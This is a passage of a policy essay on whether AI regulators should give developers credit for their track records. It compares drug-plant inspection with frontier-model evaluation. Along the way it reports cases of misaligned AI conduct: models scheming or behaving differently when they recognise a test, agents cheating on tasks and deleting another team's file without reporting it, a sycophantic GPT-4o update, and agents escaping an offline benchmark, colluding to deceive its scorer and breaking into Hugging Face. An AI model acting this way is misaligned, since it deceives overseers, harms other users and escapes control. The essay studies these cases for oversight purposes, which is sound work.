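This makes sense only if an inspection predicts how the plant will perform later. Ball, Siemsen and Shah tested that in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), using seven years of data on medical-device plants and the investigators who visited them. Inspection results helped to predict recalls, but the risk of a later recall also rose with the investigator's familiarity with the plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk was about a fifth higher after the second and more than half higher after the third.

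Ball and colleagues suspected complacency and recommended rotating investigators. Some of the pattern could have another cause, such as the FDA tending to send the same people back to troubled plants. But rotation is easy to arrange, and AI evaluators also risk becoming complacent. A tester who has worked with one developer's staff through six models knows where to look but may also expect to find the usual results.

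### When the data are false

Inspection schedules deal with companies that make mistakes, but the FDA has a separate policy for companies that lie to it. It adopted *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), usually known as the Application Integrity Policy, after the generic drug scandal of 1989. According to the agency's compliance guide, *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities*, such acts can cast doubt on some or all of a company's submissions. The guide covers medical devices and food additives as well as drugs.

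The FDA then checks whether the company's data are valid before it reviews the science. In the model letter in FDA's *AIP Procedures 1-2 Attachments and Exhibits*, the agency tells the company that it will defer scientific review of the affected applications, including new ones, until it has settled that question. The agency can still continue a review when doing so is clearly in the interest of public health. The company can regain the FDA's confidence through corrective action, such as an outside audit of its data.

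Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, became the best-known case. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a director there, reviewed the company's records at his manager's request and found invented test results for drugs sold in many countries. He resigned in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August.

FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, in February 2006, and the agency sent a warning letter in June. Federal agents searched the company's New Jersey offices in February 2007. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and another factory, Dewas. It exempted capsules of the antiviral drug ganciclovir because Ranbaxy was their only US supplier.

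On 25 February 2009, three and a half years after Thakur's first message, the FDA applied the integrity policy to Paonta Sahib and stopped reviewing applications that relied on its data. Much of the fraud concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts on the shelf. Staff had run tests on the same day or within a few days of each other instead of months apart, and had kept some samples in a refrigerator.

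The policy did not cover the whole company. In November 2011 the FDA approved Ranbaxy's copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, made in New Jersey, and a year later the company recalled dozens of batches that might have contained tiny glass particles. In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a court-enforced agreement that required outside experts to check its factories and data. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims.

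The FDA later blocked drugs from two other Ranbaxy factories, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014. At Toansa, inspectors found that staff had retested failed ingredients until they got a passing result. This suggests that dishonesty at one site was evidence about the others, although the FDA was also inspecting Ranbaxy more closely by then.

A regulator of AI models could adopt the integrity policy's central idea and stop relying on a company's own evidence once the company has falsified some of it. An outside laboratory would have to repeat the tests before the regulator considered a new model, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The regulator would have to act much faster than the FDA did, since a developer releasing a model every quarter would have released fourteen between Thakur's message and the FDA's decision. The FDA also depended on a single supplier for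 ganciclovir. An AI regulator should avoid that position, because a government that cannot do without a developer's model will find it hard to suspend that developer.

### Old approvals and distant factories

A factory can also pass every test at the start and get worse later. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), Noh, Gray, Ball and colleagues traced generic drugs to the plants that made them and compared Indian-made drugs with American-made ones that had the same active ingredient and dosage form and were taken the same way. The Indian-made drugs had 54 percent more reports of severe harm, meaning hospitalisation, disability or death. Older generics accounted for most of the difference. Noh and colleagues think competition pushes prices down as a drug ages, so some makers cut costs in ways that damage quality.

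The reports are voluntary and do not prove that a drug caused the harm, and a country's average is a poor guide to a particular factory. Inspecting every Indian plant more heavily on this evidence would punish the careful ones. The finding about age is more useful, because the same FDA approval covered a drug in its first year and its tenth, although the pressures on its maker had changed.

### Rules for earning and losing credit

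A scheme that rewards a good record with lighter inspection has to specify which results count. The ISO rules count only a batch's "original inspection" and ignore batches that a producer has repaired and resubmitted. AI regulators would need the same rule. If a model fails and then passes after the developer patches it, the pass may justify releasing it, but the failure should stay on the record, unlike at Toansa, where staff in effect counted only the last attempt.

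The results should also come from checks that the company could not prepare for. The FDA had usually given foreign factories notice of inspections, often weeks ahead, but in May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad. A year without reported incidents should therefore not be enough by itself to qualify an AI developer for lighter inspection.

Developers should earn credit slowly and lose it quickly, as in both ISO systems, except when they promptly report their own failures. The affected model should still get a full examination immediately, since the fault is equally dangerous whoever found it. But the developer could keep its place in a faster queue.

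Lighter treatment also needs an end date, because inspectors may not come back on schedule. In September 2024 the Associated Press found that about 2,000 drug makers had not had a routine FDA inspection since before the COVID-19 pandemic. Without an end date, a backlog lets companies keep credit for good past results longer than anyone intended. For AI developers, credit should end after a fixed period or when there is a new model, owner or training method, whichever comes first.

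Full inspections must continue even for companies with the best records, because lighter checks produce cleaner records. If a light test catches one serious defect in five, a developer whose models are all defective will still pass three tests in a row 51 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for a test that catches four in five. A regulator that moves a developer to light tests therefore can't take a string of passes on them as proof of merit.

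Choosing the full inspections at random prevents a developer from saving its best work for them. Suppose a developer makes 20 minor updates a year and the reviewer fully tests five at random. A single bad update would escape the full test 75 percent of the time, but four bad updates would all escape only 28 percent of the time. Random checks therefore usually expose bad habits but often miss a single disastrous lapse. They suit minor updates and office visits, but a new frontier model should get the full test every time.

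### Why a bad record counts for more

A poor record can justify extra scrutiny even if a good one does not justify relief. In the earlier invented example, where 5 percent of models have a serious hidden defect, one clean release lowers the estimated defect rate for a new developer from 5 to 4.8 percent, while one release with such a defect raises it to 9.5 percent. Serious defects are rare, so finding one is informative, whereas even a fairly careless developer usually produces clean releases.

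Fraud strengthens the asymmetry. Reviewers depend on developers for much of their information, and one proven forgery makes all of it doubtful, but a long history of honest reports does not show that the latest one is accurate. Testing a dangerous model too little could also do far more harm to other people than some weeks of unnecessary testing would do to the developer of a sound one.

A company that has failed once needs a way out of extra scrutiny, or it has no reason to improve. In the invented example, a developer with one defect on its record would need 19 further clean releases, or nearly five years at four a year, to bring its estimate back down to 5 percent. The FDA's integrity policy offers a faster way back because the agency considers what the company has changed. An AI developer could likewise leave the stricter regime once outsiders confirmed that it had fixed the procedure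 that failed, and its next model would then face the ordinary full test.

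## What testing each model alone shows and misses

If reviewers give a new frontier model no credit for its developer's track record, they need to assess the model in full. That assessment leaves gaps, some of which they can fill only by looking at the developer.

### From a named version to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that writes software, runs code and searches the web. The reviewers first specify which weights, tools and safeguards they are assessing, how much information the agent keeps between sessions, and who will use it. These details matter because the same weights could do much less damage in a simple chat window.

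Evaluators then test the model for dangerous capabilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks that require the same skills, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer has to deal with the risk before going further. Some evaluators also run "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task.

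Tests of behaviour cover what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Evaluators often use honeypots, staged situations where the model could get ahead by cheating or deceiving someone. In tests of safeguards, people try to get past the model's refusals, filters and monitoring, as an attacker would. Those results matter most when capability tests have shown that the model can do something dangerous.

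The developer now has to use these results to justify a decision. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three arguments a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try. A coding agent good enough to sell can probably also find security holes, so its developer would have trouble arguing that it is unable to cause harm.

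Monitoring a model after release shows whether the safety argument holds in use. Monitoring can start before release, while only the company's staff have access to the model. After several incidents, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks and turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in use.

### DeepMind's safety case

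In industries such as rail and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and update it for as long as the system runs. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

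DeepMind argued that a scheming model used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and matched the most skilled humans at acting without its overseers noticing. DeepMind then used stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes an outside review of this argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers found the case unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, but they found that the test results only weakly supported its most important claims. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and much less to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

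The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out runaway orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary controls. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to DeepMind's broadest claim, that the model could not cause severe harm. It is weaker evidence about scheming, since nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to cause harm.

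The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered Gemini alone or Gemini with tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind would spend those months improving several of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe.

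They wanted DeepMind to state which decision the case supported, describe the exact system and its users, explain how it had designed the tests and chosen the pass marks, and list the changes that would invalidate the case. Ideally, it would also let trusted reviewers rerun the tests and read records of the model at work. DeepMind had clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

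The gaps that the review found in the argument do not show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers worked from published documents and were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. Some of the criticisms, such as the lack of a formal log of hazards, matter much less if the case was research. But a regulator that received the same document in support of a release would have had good reason to ask for more.

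### Failing to find a danger

If a model carries out a simulated cyberattack, testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed under those conditions. For example, a model that succeeds in 1 percent of independent attempts has more than a one-in-three chance of failing every attempt in a test of 100, yet an attacker who let it try 1,000 times would almost certainly get at least one success.

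To conclude from failed attempts that a model is safe, Barnett and Thiergart point out, evaluators have to assume that

- they have thought of every important route to harm,
- a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one, and
- they have drawn out the model's full ability.

The last assumption makes results depend on the evaluators' effort. A team that gives the model better tools, more attempts or extra training may see it succeed where another team reported no success. For misuse, evaluators can try to stay ahead of attackers by testing a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions may be justifiable for misuse, but they see no current way to justify them for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might find a route to harm that no human would consider, or deliberately do badly on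 the test.

Doubts about each part of an argument also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks whose seven parts all had to be true. If the parts are independent, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. With 90 percent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion drops to 48 percent. A developer can increase confidence by supporting one claim with several different kinds of evidence, so that the conclusion is still supported if one turns out to be wrong.

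The six people who reviewed DeepMind's case might have finished in about three weeks if they had worked full time, which is close to the EU code's 20 business days for most model evaluations. But they examined only one argument about one risk, and they did not run the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also complicates testing. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test 10 to 15 percent of the time in behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognised tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

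A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic has begun to look for signs of this in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, internal activity suggested that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice. The share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with those for Sonnet 4.5, which are based only on what the model wrote.

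The problem extends beyond one company. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a tool to identify the tests that models recognise most easily, so that evaluators can replace or disguise those tests.

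It is less clear how much evaluation awareness distorts test results. As cheema complains, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 hardly addresses whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect, with conflicting results.

Some models behave better when they detect signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but Anthropic found something similar by another method. In a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the company says that suppressing one internal sign of test awareness led to moderately more misbehaviour.

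OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was supposed to measure had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions pushed the results in opposite directions. Here, a model's wrong guess about a test's purpose seems to have affected the results more than its awareness of being tested.

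Some studies have found only limited changes in behaviour when models said they were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one such study.

A reviewer can check for evaluation awareness by running the same task with and without signs of a test and seeing how much the model's behaviour changes. A large change means the ordinary score is a poor guide to real use. Marking every model down by a fixed amount wouldn't correct the scores, because even the direction of the error varies.

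### What reviewers still need from the developer

Reviewers who ignore a developer's reputation still depend on the developer's honesty, because it gives them access to the model, describes the training, and often supplies the test results.

Information about a model's training matters because a test loses much of its value once the model has trained on something similar. Anthropic found that some of its honeypots for Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled situations it had used in training. During post-training, the share of these honeypots in which the model mentioned a test rose from 20 to 80 percent. The evaluation organisation METR found that Opus 4.6 behaved well on the published prompts of a well-known experiment but misbehaved when METR reworded them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes both cases. Outsiders can reword prompts, as METR did, but only Anthropic could compare its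 tests with its training data.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally trained Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 on their written reasoning in about 7.8 percent of training episodes. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor, making it less useful as evidence. A reviewer could not have reliably discovered the accidental training by reading the models' reasoning.

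A developer that hides such facts can make a bad model look good, much as Bolar made its drug look good by sending a laboratory someone else's capsules. Reviewers can reduce this risk by running tests themselves, inspecting training records and checking that the version they tested is the one in use.

A review just before public release also comes too late to catch problems during internal deployment, when only the company's staff are using the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how a model could weaken the company's safety systems during this period, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much. The model might have access to the code that runs its own tests, and any weakness it leaves could be exploited by a later model.

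After release, an update can make the tested version obsolete, or the system around the model can change while the weights stay the same. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, note that an agent with a lasting memory may store misleading information from one session and act on it in another. They regard safety as a property of the whole system in which people use a model, including its tools, its memory and the staff who supervise it.

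Testing a model cannot reveal hazards that come from the company, such as poor protection of the model's weights. Kasneci and Kasneci also warn of human oversight that exists only on paper, because the people responsible lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene. A test of the model also cannot show whether managers will listen to an engineer who wants to delay a release. Boeing's simulator session produced a warning about MCAS, but the warning did not reach the FAA.

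Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that tests of the product alone cannot justify using an AI system that could cause severe harm. They also want evidence that the company controls changes to its models, protects its tests from tampering, gives someone the power to stop a release, and employs competent safety staff. A new company can supply this evidence just as well as an established one can.

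### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Many people who want the state to judge each frontier model before release have the FDA in mind. Carpenter and Ezell examined what makes drug approval work and whether the same conditions exist for AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The tests matter because the regulator can refuse a product whose tests were poor.

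| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | Usually a particular molecule | Weights, tools and safeguards that developers and their customers keep changing |
| Known dangers | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Dangers that may have no precedent, with few agreed ways to measure them |
| Tests the regulator can see | Companies register a drug before studying it in people | Developers can test privately and may not document everything |
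| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors, insurers and patents make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need big data centres, but smaller or foreign projects may escape notice |
| A manageable industry | Known companies with staff who deal with the regulator | A few well-known developers, and many less visible firms that adapt their models |

Carpenter and Ezell thought the most serious obstacles were that a government would struggle to enforce rigorous testing and limits on development, and that AI evaluations have little in common with drug trials, whose large samples let regulators estimate the probability of well-understood harms. Testers tend to examine the disasters they have already imagined. Before 2008, for example, financial stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

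Unlike a rejected drug, which does little harm if it isn't sold, a rejected AI model can still be stolen or used inside the company that built it, so a veto over public release may come too late.

Drug regulation is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. The agency also often accepts indirect measures, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival, much as AI evaluators use stand-in tasks. But doctors have understood the way many drug risks develop for decades, while AI evaluators have had only a few years to learn which test results predict harm.

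Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval of AI models. US drug law began in 1906 without any power to block a drug before sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works only in 1962. Lighter rules on reporting and testing could likewise prepare the way for AI approval. They add that gradual learning is a poor plan if people cannot recover from the first severe failure.

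### Testing the new model or trusting the old one

Most of these weaknesses would also affect a decision to rely on the record of a developer's earlier models. Those models' good results came largely from the same kinds of test, limited in the same way by what testers thought to try and how hard they tried. Applying the results to a new model requires further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart explain that to predict a future model's dangers from an existing one, evaluators must assume, among other things, that warning signs will appear early enough before the dangerous ability for someone to act on them.

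Evidence of behaviour in real use exists for an earlier model but not for a new one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this evidence to test a new model. They took anonymised conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write its own. They counted how often the new model misbehaved to forecast how often it would do so after release, then compared the forecast with what happened.

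For GPT-5.4, they also compared the forecast with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the model's predecessor. The test of the new model was closer for 11 of 20 kinds, and its average accuracy was no better. The test was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

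A model's predecessor is a good guide to the behaviours that change little between the two models. But a reviewer who relies on it can't tell in advance which behaviours those will be, and the large changes matter most for safety. This is the best argument for testing the new model itself, even with imperfect tests.

The test also seriously underestimated one form of cheating, called "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns of conversation, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which better engineering might reduce. The study covered misbehaviour common enough to count in ordinary conversations, so it provides little evidence about rare catastrophes.

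The method did well on evaluation awareness. The new models judged these simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as real ones, and far less often than traditional evaluations. Outside researchers can also use the method with public collections of conversations, but their forecasts are weaker than those OpenAI can make from its private data. An independent reviewer therefore still needs the developer's cooperation to run the best version of the test.

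## Whether AI developers' records predict their next models

For GPT-5.4, the previous model's record predicted misbehaviour as well, on average, as OpenAI's test of the new model. The developer's wider record might improve the forecast if some companies reliably make safer models than others. So far, the evidence on whether they do consists of a few company ratings, some checks on companies' promises and a handful of shared tests.

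A company's written procedures, its record of keeping promises, and its past results can support different conclusions. A company can write good procedures and ignore them, or keep every promise because it promised little. Reviewers mainly want to predict results, but past results are the scarcest of the three kinds of evidence.

### Company ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more capable AI, governance, and information sharing. They worked from public documents and companies' survey answers. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

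In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed only what the companies had written, and gave more points for "we will" than for "we may consider". Five companies appear in both ratings.

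| Company | AI Safety Index (maximum 4.3) | Framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% |

The frameworks scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on every point would have scored 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide, or even to establish afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

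The two ratings agree on the top two companies but disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. A third, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made firmer commitments, while other raters also counted things like safety research. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The study discloses this, but it complicates basing legal relief on such scores.

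A poor procedure can also get a high score. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process but did not judge whether the process would work. A company could get credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was so high that no model would reach it before release.

Developers' positions can also change quickly. In the seven months before July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If a regulator had based reputational credit on the earlier ranking, xAI could have applied that credit to models it released while its grade was falling.

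Nobody appears to have published a study of whether such ratings predict later incidents. The first Index came out only in 2024, and a study of nine companies could detect only a very strong relationship. Data on outcomes are also scarce. Bengio and colleagues note that developers release models so quickly that researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work.

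### Promises kept and withdrawn

Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

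Each of those zeros may mean either that the company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, and a company has good reasons to keep some of its security arrangements secret.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed did so, but six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not. A company could keep the promise just by publishing a document, and Cohere kept it with the framework that scored 8 percent. Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no framework when it came fifth in the July 2026 Index.

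Developers don't always follow the safety frameworks they publish. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4 also exceeded specific thresholds for cyber capabilities in a draft of the framework, and the final version, published that August, no longer included those thresholds.

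The strongest promises were pledges, once included in several companies' frameworks, to pause unilaterally if a model came close to certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some now make them depend on what competitors do. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the changes in the third version of its policy, from February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

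Some revisions made frameworks stronger. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment. A company may have an honest reason to drop a rule, for instance because pausing alone would achieve little while its rivals continued. Stelling and colleagues recommend logs that explain each change, because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without them.

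For prediction, when companies withdrew their pledges to pause matters more than why. The pledges required nothing of the companies while their models were far from the danger threshold, so every company that made one kept it. Companies began to withdraw the pledges as their models approached the point where keeping them would have been expensive. The earlier years of compliance therefore provided very little evidence about what the companies would do next.

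### The GPT-4o update

A developer's results can change abruptly even when the model's name stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had made several changes, including rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

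OpenAI had by then made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality without a comparable failure. Those updates were a poor guide to the one that failed because the company had trained them with a different mix of rewards. A capability test would not have revealed the problem either, because the model had become more dangerous to some users without getting better at hacking or chemistry.

In this case, OpenAI's procedures at the time were more informative than its history of past updates. An inspector who had asked how OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against good measured results might have seen the weakness beforehand. OpenAI later changed that procedure and said it would block a launch over such doubts even when the measurements looked good.

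### From no successes to every run

Dangerous capabilities can change as sharply as behaviour did in the GPT-4o case. The UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's models attack its hardest simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra, which followed within months, took over the network in every run it completed, as did GPT-6.2 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

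The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to compromise it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Part of the jump may also come from the choice of models, since OpenAI sells both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute compared a Sol with two Astras.

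OpenAI may have been equally careful with all three models, but a record of careful work doesn't limit what the next model can do. A regulator who had relaxed checks because GPT-5.6 Sol could not break in would have been relying on a result that was out of date within months. However, OpenAI had given both Astra models its highest cyber-risk rating, "Critical", and the institute thought the results supported this. The company's new tests were accurate, whereas its older models' results would have been misleading.

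### Several models on the same test

A fair comparison of developers requires giving the same test to several models from each. Many published comparisons include only one model per developer. A table that the Future of Life Institute (2025) took from Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark is typical. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, scores ranged from 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4. With only one model from each developer, the table cannot show whether a score reflects the developer's general practices or is particular to that model.

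On some measures the developer does seem to matter. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess. It took the questions that each model failed to answer correctly and calculated the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of responding that it didn't know. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A few weeks later the firm reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

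The two Google models were 7 points apart, while the nearest competitor was 39 points from them. However, the firm ran Opus 5.5 and Astra at maximum effort and Carbon at a lower setting, "high". A model that reasons for longer may be more or less likely to guess, so some of the gap could come from the settings. Also, only one developer had two models in the comparison.

According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of one year's tests, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. For DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, risk scores on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons rose and then fell. Risk scores rose sharply for xAI's Grok on loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan on biology. That year, a model's score would have predicted its successor's well for GPT and Claude but poorly for Grok. However, a reviewer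 could not have known at the start of the year which families would stay steady.

The most useful data so far come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One test covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to make a task look finished. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

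Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The table shows how often ten of them cheated.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
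| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | The Gemini 4 model that cheated most | 19.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

OpenAI's models did best, so knowing who developed a model helps somewhat in predicting how it will do. But Google's models differ from one another by up to 55 percentage points, about twice the gap between Google's average and OpenAI's. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

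These figures allow a rough estimate of the weight to give a developer's earlier models. In the credibility formula, that weight is n/(n + k), where n is the number of earlier models and k is the ratio of the variation within developers to the variation between them. For the nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, k is about 3.2, so three earlier models would get a weight of 48 percent, and the average for all developers would get the rest. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, k falls to 0.8 and the weight rises to 79 percent.

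An estimate that changes this much when one model is dropped is a weak basis for policy. A standard statistical test shows that if developers did not differ, chance would still produce differences as large as those among the nine remaining models about one time in four. The figures for individual models are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. The ten models are only half of those tested, and press reports tend to pick out the extremes.

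Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models each and would support a better estimate, but nobody seems to have published one. In the few results the firm highlights, models from the same developer look similar. Attackers got past the chemical safeguards in 1.4 percent of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 percent on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 percent on Gemini 4 Neon.

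A good result on one hazard also doesn't carry over to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A regulator that gave OpenAI credit because its models rarely cheated would have no reason to extend that credit to prompt injection.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

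The agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline while working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

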